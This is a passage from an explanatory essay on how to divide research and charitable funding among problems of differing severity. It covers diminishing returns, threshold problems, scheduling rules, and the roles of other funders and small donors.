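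Health research has a more natural unit of output, which is deaths prevented. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease fell at about the same rate as it did for seed yields. This is some evidence that returns diminish strongly in medicine.

In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science, in which the number of first-rate results grows more slowly than the volume of ordinary ones. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) compared this law with publication records from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The logarithmic law fitted both, except in their early phases, when a square-root law fitted better. If the output of a young field grows with the square root of effort, η is 0.5, and a planner dividing effort between two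 young fields should favour the more important one by much more than the proportional rule does. However, the relationship between the growth in researchers and the growth in first-rate contributors fluctuated widely, so a funder couldn't have relied on either curve over a few years.

All these series follow a field over decades, during which regulations, wages and knowledge from other fields also changed. So they don't directly show what would have happened if more people had worked on the same problem at the same time, which is what a planner dividing this year's budget wants to know.

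### What happens when effort grows at one moment

Economists separate these two effects with an equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

Here A is the level of a technology (not problem A) and I is current research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances, and λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work on it at once. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as many researchers. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

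For a one-year budget, progress is proportional to I^λ, so the marginal return is proportional to I^(λ−1) and η is 1 − λ. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020) that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort. Economists sometimes call this "stepping on toes", because researchers working at the same time may duplicate one another's work or struggle to divide tasks.

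*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of how ideas or patents respond to research effort. The exponents range from about 0.1 to 0.56 (η from 0.9 to 0.44), so doubling effort raises output by between 7 and 47 per cent. Most of these figures suggest that returns diminish somewhat more slowly than logarithmic returns, at least within a single year. Over a longer period β also matters, because this year's discoveries leave harder ones for next year.

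These estimates are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Research on a technology often draws on other fields, and it is unclear how much of that work to count. Erdil and colleagues found that in many cases no measure of effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. This probably reflects poor data more than useless research. If analysts measure the wrong kind of effort, output will seem to respond to effort less than it does, and their estimate of η will be too high. Spending data can also mislead, because when a field already employs most of the suitable scientists, extra money may raise their wages instead of buying more research. Returns to *money* then fall faster than returns to labour. Smooth curves also cannot predict when progress will jump, as it did for the chess program Stockfish when its developers added neural networks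 in 2020.

Some evidence that looks relevant doesn't show how fast returns diminish on a whole problem. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) compares individual researchers' funding with their papers and citations, and finds that output rises less than proportionally with funding. This is a reason to spread grants over more researchers, but not necessarily over more diseases, because a larger budget for one disease can fund more researchers instead of giving each one more money. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) estimates that a pound spent on research produces £5 to £20 of social value. Those returns are high, but the estimate doesn't show whether the next pound would produce as much as earlier ones, or how quickly returns would fall in one field compared with another.

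### What funders assume

A funder can also estimate η from the grants it could make. If it makes its best grants first, the return on its last dollar is the cost-effectiveness of the worst grant it makes, which funders often call their bar. If halving the bar lets a funder spend twice as much, doubling its budget halves its marginal return, so η is 1. If halving the bar lets it spend four times as much, η is 0.5.

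More generally, suppose the money a funder can spend at or above a cost-effectiveness of q is proportional to q^(−α) (a Pareto distribution, or power law). After it has spent x, its marginal return is proportional to x^(−1/α), so η is 1/α. Marginal returns therefore fall slowly when many opportunities are only slightly worse than the best ones, and quickly when the next-best ones are much worse.

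Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, published an estimate of this kind in 2021. It used an η of 0.375 for the opportunities found by GiveWell, which searches for highly cost-effective charities in global health and development. At that value, doubling the funding reduces the marginal return by 23 per cent, and halving the minimum acceptable marginal return allows more than six times as much spending. The foundation expected returns to be closer to logarithmic for research and advocacy, because this work depends more on finding the right people.

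*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) uses invented figures to illustrate how returns can diminish at different rates. The first $10 million for a charity that distributes bednets might do 1,100 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The next $10 million might do 1,000 times as much, because the charity can expand to a place with only slightly less malaria. For a charity that researches malaria treatments, the figures might be 2,000 and then 500, because there may not be enough specialists to hire. A funder that requires at least 950 times as much good per dollar would give $20 million to bednets and $10 million to research. If it raised that threshold to 1,050, it would halve its bednet funding and give the same amount to research.

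If returns diminish more slowly on one problem than on another, the best shares change with the size of the budget, which is a problem for any rule with fixed shares. A 10 per cent rise in the bar should reduce spending by 22 per cent where η is 0.375, but by only 9 per cent where returns are logarithmic. The proportional rule would cut spending on both problems by the same percentage, since their severity hasn't changed.

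Open Philanthropy's actual spending has swung in this way. In 2022 its model suggested a bar of 1,100 to 1,200, and it planned to give $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations. It later raised its bar and, as Open Philanthropy's *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* explains, cut this support to $100 million a year. *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman 2025) puts the bar at slightly over 2,000 by November 2025 but gives no new value for η. If nothing else had changed, raising the bar from 1,150 to 2,000 would have reduced the best level of spending by about 77 per cent with an η of 0.375, or 43 per cent with logarithmic returns. The actual cut was 71 per cent. This only weakly supports the flatter curve, because Open Philanthropy had used such a curve in its planning, and because GiveWell's opportunities and other donors'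 gifts also changed.

Returns must eventually diminish, because a problem contains only so much harm. Open Philanthropy notes that about 5 million children under five die each year. At the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's marginal grants in 2021, preventing all these deaths would cost $20 billion to $35 billion a year. To absorb more than about $3 billion a year, a programme ten times as cost-effective would have to do as much good as ending child mortality. Exceptionally good opportunities must therefore run out fairly soon as spending grows.

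The next table shows what the various values of η would imply for A and B, where A is ten times as severe.

| Evidence | η | Best ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's opportunities, as modelled by Open Philanthropy | 0.375 | 464 to 1 |
| Earlier estimates for ideas and patents | 0.44 to 0.9 | between 187 to 1 and 13 to 1 |
| Early phases of mathematics and physics | 0.5 | 100 to 1 |
| Later phases of mathematics and physics | 1 | 10 to 1 |
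| Money saved on a 20 per cent experience curve | 1.3 | 6 to 1 |

Although the ratios vary widely, the proportional split for A and B never wastes more than about 6 per cent of an 11-unit budget in this range. If there were a hundred problems like B instead of one, and η were 0.375, the proportional split would waste about 43 per cent.

The ratio of 464 to 1 doesn't apply when A differs from B only in covering ten times as many similar villages. Proportional shares are then best whatever the value of η. Bednet distribution is closer to this case than research is.

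But when returns diminish slowly, differences in cost-effectiveness also move the best split further from proportional shares. If two equally severe diseases have an η of 0.375, and a dollar does 20 per cent more good on the first than on the second when both have the same funding, the first should get about 63 per cent more money. With logarithmic returns, it should get only 20 per cent more. So even where there is a good case for proportional shares in delivering aid, small differences in cost-effectiveness can matter more than they would in research.

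### Causes where returns may barely fall

The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Diminishing returns* says Michael Dickens found "no detectable" diminishing returns in animal advocacy or in work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Dickens was more cautious in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?* (2016). He expected returns to fall as the best projects became crowded, but argued that Open Philanthropy, which could then spend about $200 million a year, was nowhere near the point where this would justify funding much weaker causes.

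He estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages were about a thousand times as cost-effective as a grant for criminal justice reform. He thought it implausible that the campaigns' returns would fall a thousandfold before funding for farm animal advocacy had grown at least tenfold. On these estimates, the foundation should put $100 million a year into helping animals before spending anything on criminal justice.

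This argument doesn't require constant returns. For a tenfold increase in funding to reduce returns a thousandfold, η would have to be 3, far above any value in the table. With logarithmic returns, funding would have to grow a thousandfold to reduce returns that much. The cost-effectiveness estimate is the weaker part of the argument, since it depends on how bad a year in a cage is for a hen. By Dickens's figures, the two grants would be equally good if a year in prison were between 1,100 and 7,200 times as bad as a year in a cage. He finds that implausible, but people who give animals very little moral weight would not.

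His argument about existential risk depends more on how much others spend. The US government was spending about $6 billion a year on biosecurity, so another $200 million would have increased spending by about 3 per cent. On a logarithmic curve, the marginal return would have fallen by about the same percentage, too little for any funder to notice. AI safety research received less than $10 million a year. Adding $200 million would have multiplied its funding more than twentyfold, and on the same curve the marginal return would have fallen by over 95 per cent. Dickens accepted that returns might fall in such a small field. A funder can therefore see almost no decline in one field and a steep decline in another even when both have the same curve.

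*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the same forum, argues more generally that diminishing returns are less likely in altruistic work than among firms in a market. Returns diminish when people take the best opportunities first. Firms can use profits to find those opportunities, but donors often have no such guide. If earlier donors chose villages almost at random, the next village may be as good a place to work as the last. This argument is more plausible for aid than for research, because in Cotton-Barratt's model researchers solve the easiest problems first even when they can't tell which ones they are.

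Some work has increasing returns at first. Dickens suspects that most charitable activities start this way, like a firm whose average costs fall as it grows, but that few are still at this stage. Wagner-Döbler found constant or increasing returns in nineteenth-century mathematics when he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms. Proportional shares can work badly when returns increase at first, especially for small problems. Suppose the first five units of effort on a rare disease go on training specialists and building a laboratory, and only later units help patients. If the disease's proportional share is one unit, that unit helps no patients, so the funder should give the disease either much more than its share or nothing.

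## What if a problem pays off only once it is solved?

A threshold problem yields little or nothing until people have spent enough effort to solve it. For example, a bridge carries no traffic until it is finished. The rare disease that needs five units of training and equipment before any patient benefits is a mild case. Suppose A takes exactly 11 units to solve and B takes 2. The proportional split, 10 units for A and 1 for B, solves neither, while putting all 11 units into A removes ten-elevenths of the harm.

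### Known costs

A funder that knows what each problem costs to solve must choose which ones to finish. Suppose it has 12 units of funding and faces three threshold problems.

| Problem | Severity | Cost to solve | Harm removed per unit | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 5.2 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 1.17 | 3.7 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 3.1 |

Dividing the budget in proportion to severity solves none of the problems. If the funder starts with the worst problem, it solves P and has 4 units left, which aren't enough to solve another. Ranking the problems by value for money gives the same result, because P also offers the best value per unit. The best choice is to skip P and solve Q and R, which together cost exactly 12 units and remove 13 units of harm instead of 10. Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem. No formula for shares can solve it, because the answer depends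 on which costs fit within the budget.

The fit matters less when new money arrives every year and the funder can continue unfinished work. Suppose it gets 2 units a year, and each severity figure is now the harm a problem does per year until someone solves it. The best policy is then to solve the problems one at a time, in descending order of the ratio of annual harm to cost. Operations researchers call this Smith's rule, and *A Tight 2-Approximation for Preemptive Stochastic Scheduling* (Megow and Vredeveld, 2014) describes it as the optimal way to order jobs of known length on a single machine. The funder solves P after 4 years, Q after 7 and R after 10, and the three problems do a total of 149 units of harm before they are solved.

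If the funder instead divides each year's money among the unsolved problems in proportion to severity, it solves none of them for nine years and then all three during the tenth. The problems do 219 units of harm in total, nearly 50% more. The proportional split delays the solutions to P and Q without solving R any sooner.

### S-shaped curves

People rarely know exactly how much effort a problem will take to solve. More often, the chance of success rises slowly with effort, then quickly, then slowly again. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a study of 4,274 lines of business in which the chance of getting a patent rose with research spending in this way. The benefit of vaccinating against a contagious disease follows a similar curve. The first few vaccinations do little for anyone except the people who receive them, but once enough people are immune, the disease can no longer spread easily and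 the whole community is safer.

In one of their examples, two identical projects each have a chance of success of x²/(x² + 2(1 − x)²) after x units of effort, so 1 unit guarantees success. A funder who has 0.8 units and puts them all into one project has an 89 per cent chance of success. If the funder splits them equally, as the proportional rule requires for equally severe problems, each project has only an 18 per cent chance. One project should get everything until the budget reaches 1 unit. With 1.1 units, the best split is about 0.95 and 0.15, and with 1.2 units it is about 0.8 and 0.4. From 1.225 units upwards, the two should share equally. So as the budget grows from 1 to 1.225 units, the project funded first loses more than a third of its money.

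The best split is even less predictable when projects differ in size. Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider a larger project that pays 1.8 times as much as a smaller one but needs twice the money to make the same progress. The proportional rule would give the larger project 64 per cent of any budget. In their numerical example, the larger project should get nothing when the budget is below 1.13 units and everything when it is between 1.24 and 1.63. Funding for both projects rises steadily with the budget only above 1.71 units.

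Real programmes can have the same all-or-nothing character. In *Optimal disease eradication*, Barrett and Hoel (2007) model the control of an infectious disease over time and apply their results to polio. They find that when eradication is feasible, the best programme either eradicates the disease or vaccinates at a low rate, never at a high rate that falls short of eradication. Under some conditions the choice is between eradication and no vaccination at all. A health ministry that raised its vaccination budget in step with the disease's share of the burden could easily end up at one of these intermediate rates.

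### Unknown costs

People can estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but they may not know the cost of an economical fusion reactor even to the nearest power of ten. Cotton-Barratt models problems like fusion as having a fixed difficulty, which is the amount of effort that takes them from wholly unsolved to wholly solved. Because nobody knows the difficulty beforehand, a planner has to use the probability that it is below a given amount.

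Let x now stand for the least effort that could plausibly solve a problem, y for the most, and z for the total effort that people put in. A planner with no idea of the scale can treat every order of magnitude between x and y as equally likely to contain the difficulty. The logarithm of the difficulty is then spread evenly over an interval of length ln(y/x). Effort z covers the part of that interval between ln x and ln z, which has a length of ln(z/x), so:

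chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

If the range is 1 to 1,000 units, 10 units give a one in three chance of solving the problem and 100 units give two in three. Each doubling adds 10 percentage points. The slope of the formula is 1/(z·ln(y/x)), which matches the k/z form of logarithmic returns, with k = 1/ln(y/x). So a problem whose benefit comes all at once still has smoothly diminishing returns in expectation. If several problems have equally wide ranges, the split that removes the most expected harm is again proportional to severity. A problem whose range of possible difficulty spans six orders of magnitude should get half as much as an equally severe problem whose range spans three.

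Cotton-Barratt treats the even spread as an approximation for cases where the planner would give no more than about a 30 per cent chance to any single tenfold range. He thinks the planner's real beliefs in such cases would look more like a smooth hump, but that the even spread would rarely be wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central part of the range.

Even when the approximation is good, proportional shares fail if the smaller ones are close to x, the least effort that could solve a problem. Suppose A and B could each take anywhere from 1 to 1,000 units to solve. With a budget of 11 units, the proportional split gives B 1 unit, which has no chance of solving it, so A should get everything. Giving B a share is worthwhile only once the budget passes about 28.5 units.

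The model is hard to test because people seldom record how much effort a solution took. Mathematics provides some indirect evidence. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, most recently updated in 2020. The time to proof roughly followed an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, so mathematicians had about a 0.7 per cent chance of settling an open conjecture in any given year, however old it was. This is close to what Cotton-Barratt's model predicts if total effort in mathematics grew by a steady percentage each year. But the list includes only conjectures that people remember as notable, and it records how many years each took to settle, not how much work.

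### Should people work on everything at once?

Suppose a planner faces several problems that pay off only once they are solved, and knows how much good each solution would do but not how hard any of the problems is. Cotton-Barratt conjectured that the planner should work on all of them in parallel, giving each an amount of effort proportional to the benefit of solving it. He didn't prove this, and wrote that he saw no easy way to analyse the question.

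Research on scheduling supplies much of the missing argument. Picture a single machine and a set of jobs of unknown length, each with a weight that measures how costly it is to keep that job waiting. Here the jobs are problems and the weights are their annual harm. Megow and Vredeveld set out the optimal policy, the Gittins index rule. For each unfinished job, the planner calculates:

weight × (chance of finishing within the next q hours) ÷ (expected hours of work before finishing or reaching q)

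For each job, the planner uses the q that makes the result largest. That result is the job's index, and the planner always works on the job with the highest index. If a job becomes less likely to finish in the next hour the longer it has run, the best q is as short as possible, and the index is the job's weight times its current chance of finishing per hour.

*Optimal Policy for Multi-Class Scheduling in a Single Server Queue*, by Osipova, Ayesta and Avrachenkov, applies this rule to jobs whose lengths follow Pareto distributions. The chance of such a job finishing in the next moment is roughly α/z, where z is the work already done and α is a constant. Once two jobs have the same index, the machine should work on both in a fixed ratio. The paper doesn't weight the jobs, but weighting them by severity makes the index severity × α/z. If α is the same for every problem, the planner keeps the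 indices equal by keeping z proportional to severity. The conjecture is therefore correct in this case, which matters because Cotton-Barratt considers a Pareto distribution the natural choice for someone who knows almost nothing about a problem.

Even when success is uncertain, the planner should stay with one problem until it is solved if each month of research has the same chance of success no matter how long people have already tried, because the index then never falls.

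The conjecture also fails for the range with a lower limit x and an upper limit y. After z units without success, the planner knows that the difficulty is between z and y, and the chance of success from the next unit is 1/(z·ln(y/z)). That chance falls at first but rises again as z approaches y, because a problem that can't take more than 1,000 units and is still unsolved after 990 will probably be solved soon. Suppose A and B both have an upper limit of 1,000 units and each has already received 1 unit. Under the index rule, A should get about 17 units before B gets any more. Once A has received about 167 units and B about 6, all further effort should go to A until it is solved. The ratio is higher than 10 to 1 because the planner can switch to B as soon as A is solved. A planner who had to commit the whole budget in advance would still do best with a 10 to 1 split, provided both shares were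 well above the lower limit.

These rules treat failure only as evidence that a problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) points out that failure can also mean the approach was bad. Wu models someone who divides effort between thinking of new approaches and pursuing old ones, and finds that the best search alternates between trying new ideas and returning to abandoned ones. A funder who stops supporting one approach to a disease may therefore have good reason to return to it after other approaches have failed too and the disease looks harder than expected.

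### How much to spend in total

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) shows that a funder who pays for all the work on a problem can also use the same model to set the budget.

The funder compares spending one more dollar on research today with investing the dollar and spending it on research next year. Suppose z dollars have gone into the problem so far, and another dollar adds k/z to the chance of having a solution this year. If a solution is worth B dollars a year (B is now a benefit, not problem B), spending today gains kB/z in expectation. Waiting gains interest at a rate of i. The funder should keep spending until the two are equal:

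kB/z = i, and therefore z = kB/i

Cotton-Barratt uses an interest rate of 3 per cent and a k of 1/15, which roughly matches a 50 per cent chance of success by the time total research has grown a thousandfold. Total spending to date should then be about 2.2 times the annual benefit of a solution, or about $2.2 billion for a disease that costs $1 billion a year. If the funder instead sees a two in three chance of success by the time research has grown a hundredfold, the formula gives about 4.8 times the annual benefit, though Cotton-Barratt puts it at about four.

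When k and i are the same for every problem, z is proportional to B, so the proportional rule holds for total spending to date. It doesn't hold for this year's budget if earlier spending was uneven, because spending on neglected problems should first catch up. In the special case where the benefit grows at the interest rate and funding rises smoothly, annual spending should be about kB, or $67 million for the $1 billion disease.

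The formula isn't very sensitive to guesses about how hard a problem is. In Cotton-Barratt's model, k is the chance of success by some level of effort y, divided by ln(y/z), where z is the research done so far. If a funder thinks a problem could take a million times z instead of ten times, with the same chance of success, k falls only sixfold. This gives the proportional rule some support, because problems that may need very different amounts of research can still have fairly similar values of k. Cotton-Barratt makes two exceptions, where k is close to zero. A perpetual motion machine is almost certainly impossible, and nobody could send people to other stars soon even with a large increase in effort.

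He illustrates the method with nuclear fusion, for which other people already provide funding. His rough inputs are annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion from a working technology, and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time people have spent a hundred times as much as they have so far. The expected benefit of another dollar is then:

(0.5 × 1,000) ÷ (5 × ln 100) = about $22

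If the even chance came only after ten thousand times as much spending, the figure would fall to $11. If the annual benefit were $100 billion, it would fall to about $2. So a funder who wants to improve the estimate should start with the size of the benefit. The calculation also relies on other funders not changing their plans in response and on the solution arriving all at once.

### Where the model misleads

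A planner can go wrong by treating a best guess about difficulty as a fact. Suppose the best guess is that a problem will take 100 units, other people will spend 90 before some deadline, and a charity could add 20. If the charity treats that guess as certain, it will conclude that its money turns failure into success. But if the difficulty could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 units, with each order of magnitude equally likely, going from 90 units to 110 raises the chance of success by only 4.4 percentage points, so the charity would overestimate its effect more than twentyfold.

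The same mistake can make useful work look pointless. If other people were going to spend 40 units, the charity's 20 would raise the chance of success by 8.8 percentage points. Judged by the best guess of 100, the money would seem to achieve nothing, because the total would be only 60. Aiming for the threshold makes more sense when the range of possible costs is narrower. If engineers were confident that a railway would cost between 70 and 140 units, going from 90 to 110 would raise the chance of finishing it by 29 percentage points.

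Some problems are probably either very easy or almost impossible, and effort has little effect in either case. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the example of campaigning for a city council bill. The campaigner may give the bill a 50% chance because the members are undecided, or because the council will follow the mayor, who has already decided, but nobody outside knows which way. Lobbying seems much more useful when the members are undecided.

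Forethought models this by assuming that a unit of effort always shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount. If the true chance of success is p, the gain from a unit of effort is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. A campaigner who is unsure of p should expect a gain proportional to:

m(1 − m) − (variance of p)

Here m is the average of the campaigner's estimates of p. If p is certainly 0.5, the result is 0.25. If p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.99, the average is still 0.5 but the result is about 0.01, so lobbying does one twenty-fifth as much good. Even a small chance that the members really are undecided makes lobbying much more useful. If the campaigner puts that chance at 10 per cent, lobbying does about a seventh as much good as it would if they were certainly undecided.

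Forethought applied the model to the chance that humanity, if it survives, achieves a mostly great future. When it allowed for wide uncertainty about how hard this is, the expected effect of working on it fell by about 60 per cent. That correction is modest compared with a tenfold difference in severity. But the figure depends on effort shifting the log-odds by the same amount in easy and hard cases, which nobody has measured for a question of this kind.

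Known minimum costs are a more serious difficulty for proportional shares. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it. If returns had been logarithmic from the first dollar, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have been as useful as raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion. But $2 million could never have paid to develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. Early money can still be useful if it attracts more, but governments were clearly going to spend far more than $2 million whatever the first funders did.

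Cotton-Barratt describes this kind of problem as having a predictable part and an uncertain part. Suppose the predictable part costs 1,000 units and the uncertain part could cost anything from 1 to 1,000, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The first 1,001 units have no chance of solving the problem, and the next 9 have a one in three chance. A funder whose proportional share was 500 units should find partners or spend the money elsewhere, unless it can keep adding to the share each year and is able to wait.

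Suppose researchers know that a brute-force method would solve a problem with 100,000 units of effort, but they hope to find a quicker one. The chance of success may rise roughly logarithmically for most of the way, but it jumps to certainty at 100,000 units. A funder that has already paid for 90,000 units of the slow method should usually finish, even if the problem has used up its proportional share.

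### What "solvable" has to mean

Even if a problem is solvable in principle, there may be nothing useful for the next researcher to do. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, despite the enormous rewards, because "we do not have an attack".

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that tractability varies less than people tend to think, provided that returns are logarithmic and such cases are set aside. Its baseline is a problem that a doubling of effort has a 10 per cent chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for the same chance. One ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by the first doubling, and such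 opportunities are rare. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore lie between these two extremes.

A hundredfold range in tractability is still too wide for the proportional rule. If A is ten times as severe as B and equally tractable, the best split under logarithmic returns is 10 to 1 in A's favour, but if A is a hundred times less tractable, the best split is 10 to 1 in B's favour. The rule can also fail when each problem could be solved within the budget. Proportional shares of a 12-unit budget solved none of P, Q and R, although each was solvable with a known amount of effort.

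For threshold problems, "comparably solvable" has to mean that doubling the effort on each one from its proportional share would raise its chance of being solved by about the same number of percentage points. Each share must also be large enough to justify any effort needed to get started. A planner can judge this without knowing how much effort any of the problems will take to solve.

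## What should one funder or worker do when others are already at work?

The best splits worked out so far are for everyone's combined effort, which no single funder or worker controls. Someone deciding where to put their own money or time also needs to know how much others have already put into each problem.

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that the best overall split is 10 units of effort on A for every 1 on B. The marginal return on each problem is then proportional to its severity divided by the effort it already receives.

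| Effort so far on A and B | Marginal return on A | Marginal return on B | Best use of new effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 2 | 1 | All to A, for the next 5 units |
| 10 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 to A for every 1 to B |
| 10 and 0.2 | 1 | 5 | All to B, for the next 0.8 units |

When problem A already has 10 units of effort and problem B has 0.2, a newcomer should work on B, the milder problem, even if they agree that A should have ten times as much effort as B. If they had 1 unit and split it 10 to 1 in favour of A, they would do 31 per cent less good than with the best split. If A had 5 units and B had 1, splitting it 10 to 1 would do only 4 per cent less good than the best split, because most of the newcomer's unit would still go to A, where it does more good.

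Splitting your own budget in the ideal ratio works if everyone does it, since budgets split 10 to 1 add up to a total split 10 to 1. It stops working once some people split theirs differently.

### Cancer research in Britain

In 2018 the UK government spent about £130 million on cancer research, which Millum calculates was 13.2 per cent of the government health research money that could be linked to particular diseases. Cancer caused 19.7 per cent of the country's DALYs in 2016, so by the proportional rule the government seems to have spent too little. But charities spent another £353 million on cancer research, which brings cancer's share of government and charity money to about 26 per cent. Drug companies also put a lot of money into cancer, so its share of all research spending was probably even higher.

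Cancer's proportional share of the combined £1.83 billion would have been about £360 million. Charities had already supplied nearly all of this, so the government needed to add only about £7 million. The government's cancer budget was nearly twenty times too large if charity spending is counted, and a third too small if it is not.

Most comparisons of research spending with disease burden cover a single public funder. In 2009, according to Millum, governments spent about $64 billion on health research, companies more than $130 billion and non-profits more than $20 billion. Even a comparison that included every government would have left out about 70 per cent of the money. Millum finds it implausible that patients' claims on one funder are wholly independent of what other funders do for them, but he leaves open how far each funder should adjust.

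### Who should make up a shortfall?

*Health Research Funders and Justice*, a paper in the journal *Bioethics*, argues that governments and charities should all aim for a just distribution of overall research resources. This gives each funder a duty to coordinate by sharing information about its spending, planning with other funders and encouraging them to do their part. If a funder expects others to keep falling short, it also has a duty to counterbalance by skewing its own spending to make up as much of the shortfall as it can.

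Funders sometimes give more to problems that others already fund more generously. The NIH tends to give more to conditions whose charities raise more, and US federal funders favoured cystic fibrosis over sickle cell disease even though private donors already favoured it more strongly. This may happen because charities can train scientists who later win public grants, but it still widens the funding gap.

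One objection to counterbalancing is that different funders owe different things to different people. Pierson and Millum hold that all funders have general duties, such as acting justly and helping others. A funder may also have duties because of the kind of organisation it is. For example, a state may owe the benefits of research to the people who pay its taxes and obey its laws. Other duties come from a funder's past, such as a promise to a patient group or harm it has done to a community. These special duties can justify favouring some patients even when other research would do more good. A charity that raised its money by promising to fight cancer can't start funding depression research just because cancer research already has enough money.

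This objection limits who can counterbalance, but it doesn't rule out counterbalancing altogether. If charities and companies keep spending according to their missions and profits, the job falls mostly to funders with broad remits, such as governments. Pierson and Millum accept that when some organisations fail to do what they should, others may have to step in. Millum also argues that the ideal overall distribution is the same as it would be with one neutral funder. On his view, funders' different duties affect who should correct a shortfall, but not how large it is.

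However, full counterbalancing would be awkward for donors. If a government cut its cancer budget by a pound for every pound that people gave to cancer charities, donors would in effect be paying for research on other diseases. Some might stop giving if they found out.

### Working out where the next unit should go

Effective altruists often decide where the next unit of effort should go by multiplying severity, tractability and neglectedness. In *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, Michael Plant sets out definitions by the philosopher William MacAskill that make each factor a ratio. Neglectedness, for example, is the percentage increase in effort per extra dollar. Multiplying the three ratios cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar, or marginal return. In the notation used for the best split, severity is S, tractability is x·f′(x) and neglectedness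 is 1/x. Their product is S·f′(x), the quantity a planner tries to make equal across problems. An older version of the framework favoured problems that were larger, more solvable and more neglected, but gave no way to decide between a large, crowded problem and a small, neglected one.

The percentages in the framework cancel, leaving good done per dollar, so critics say the framework is just a fancier way of stating that. Separating the factors can still make estimation easier, because people often have rough figures for a problem's severity and for current spending, but no direct estimate of what the next dollar would do.

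Critics also point out that the formula breaks down for a problem nobody has worked on, because any effort is then an infinite percentage increase. The marginal return can still be finite. On the curve k·ln(1 + x/c), for example, tractability is k·x/(c + x), which is zero at zero effort, while neglectedness is infinite. Their product, the marginal return, is k/(c + x), which is k/c at zero effort. It is therefore better to estimate the marginal return directly for an untouched problem.

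A more practical worry is that people treat neglectedness as decisive on its own. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours once listed the US government's $8 billion a year of spending on climate change among the arguments against working on it. Suppose another problem is equally tractable and receives $10 million a year. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does as much good on climate change only if climate change is 800 times as severe. That is a large difference, but some problems may be that much more severe than others, so the spending figure alone can't rule out working on climate change.

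Spending in a field also matters to a newcomer only if it uses up opportunities the newcomer would take. One critic found that only four of the 76 UK animal charities listed on Wikipedia seemed to focus on factory farming, so counting all 76 would make factory farming look far more crowded than it is. Some effort also cancels out, as when one group of climate campaigners promotes nuclear power and another opposes it.

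Plant doubts that anyone can estimate a problem's tractability without particular solutions in mind. The aim is to do the most good, so the best solutions are the ones that matter, and someone who says that poverty is a higher priority than climate change is comparing the best ways they know of reducing each. Plant allows that people can dismiss a whole problem if none of its solutions would do much good. The problem may be impossible to solve, or too small to matter much, like saving a rare species of beetle. Or someone else may be about to solve it, as when another passer-by is already pulling a child out of a pond.

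For the remaining problems, a ranking is only as good as the solutions people have thought of. People who rule out a problem too early are unlikely to look at it again, and Plant suspects this is partly why effective altruists overlooked mental health.

Plant's argument is stronger for aid than for research. A donor can compare known ways of preventing malaria, but nobody can list the discoveries a research programme might produce. Cotton-Barratt could estimate the value of fusion research without assuming any particular reactor design. Plant would still use the framework for rough comparisons, followed by explicit estimates for particular solutions.

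### Should a small donor choose one cause?

The economist Steven Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argued that people should give all their charitable donations to a single cause. Suppose a donor gives a dollars to problem A and b dollars to problem B, and both gifts are tiny compared with what the problems already receive. Then:

extra good ≈ a × (marginal return on A) + b × (marginal return on B)

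A small gift barely changes a problem's marginal return, so a small donor should give every dollar to the problem where that return is highest. If a problem already receives $1 billion and returns are logarithmic, a gift of $1,000 lowers the marginal return by about one part in a million. If the next dollar does 20 per cent more good there than on any other problem, donors would have to add $200 million before a dollar did as much good elsewhere.

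Landsburg's example is a donor who plans to give first to CARE, which fights hunger, and then to the American Cancer Society. If a stranger gave to CARE, the donor wouldn't usually take that as a reason to move on to the cancer charity, and the donor's own first gift seems no better a reason. Econlib (2008), an economics website, defends this argument by arguing that only someone both extremely rich and extremely generous could turn the world's most important cause into the second most important.

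Landsburg thought that people who care about the recipients will concentrate their gifts, while people who care about their own satisfaction will enjoy supporting several charities. *Scattershot and Worthy Causes* (2006) objects that a donor can care about the recipients of more than one charity. That is a fair defence of donors' motives, but someone who cares equally about everyone can still help more by giving to one cause.

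Fairness is also a weaker reason to split a small gift than it may seem. If patients have claims to a share of everyone's combined effort, a small donor who wants to be fair should give everything to the group furthest below its fair share.

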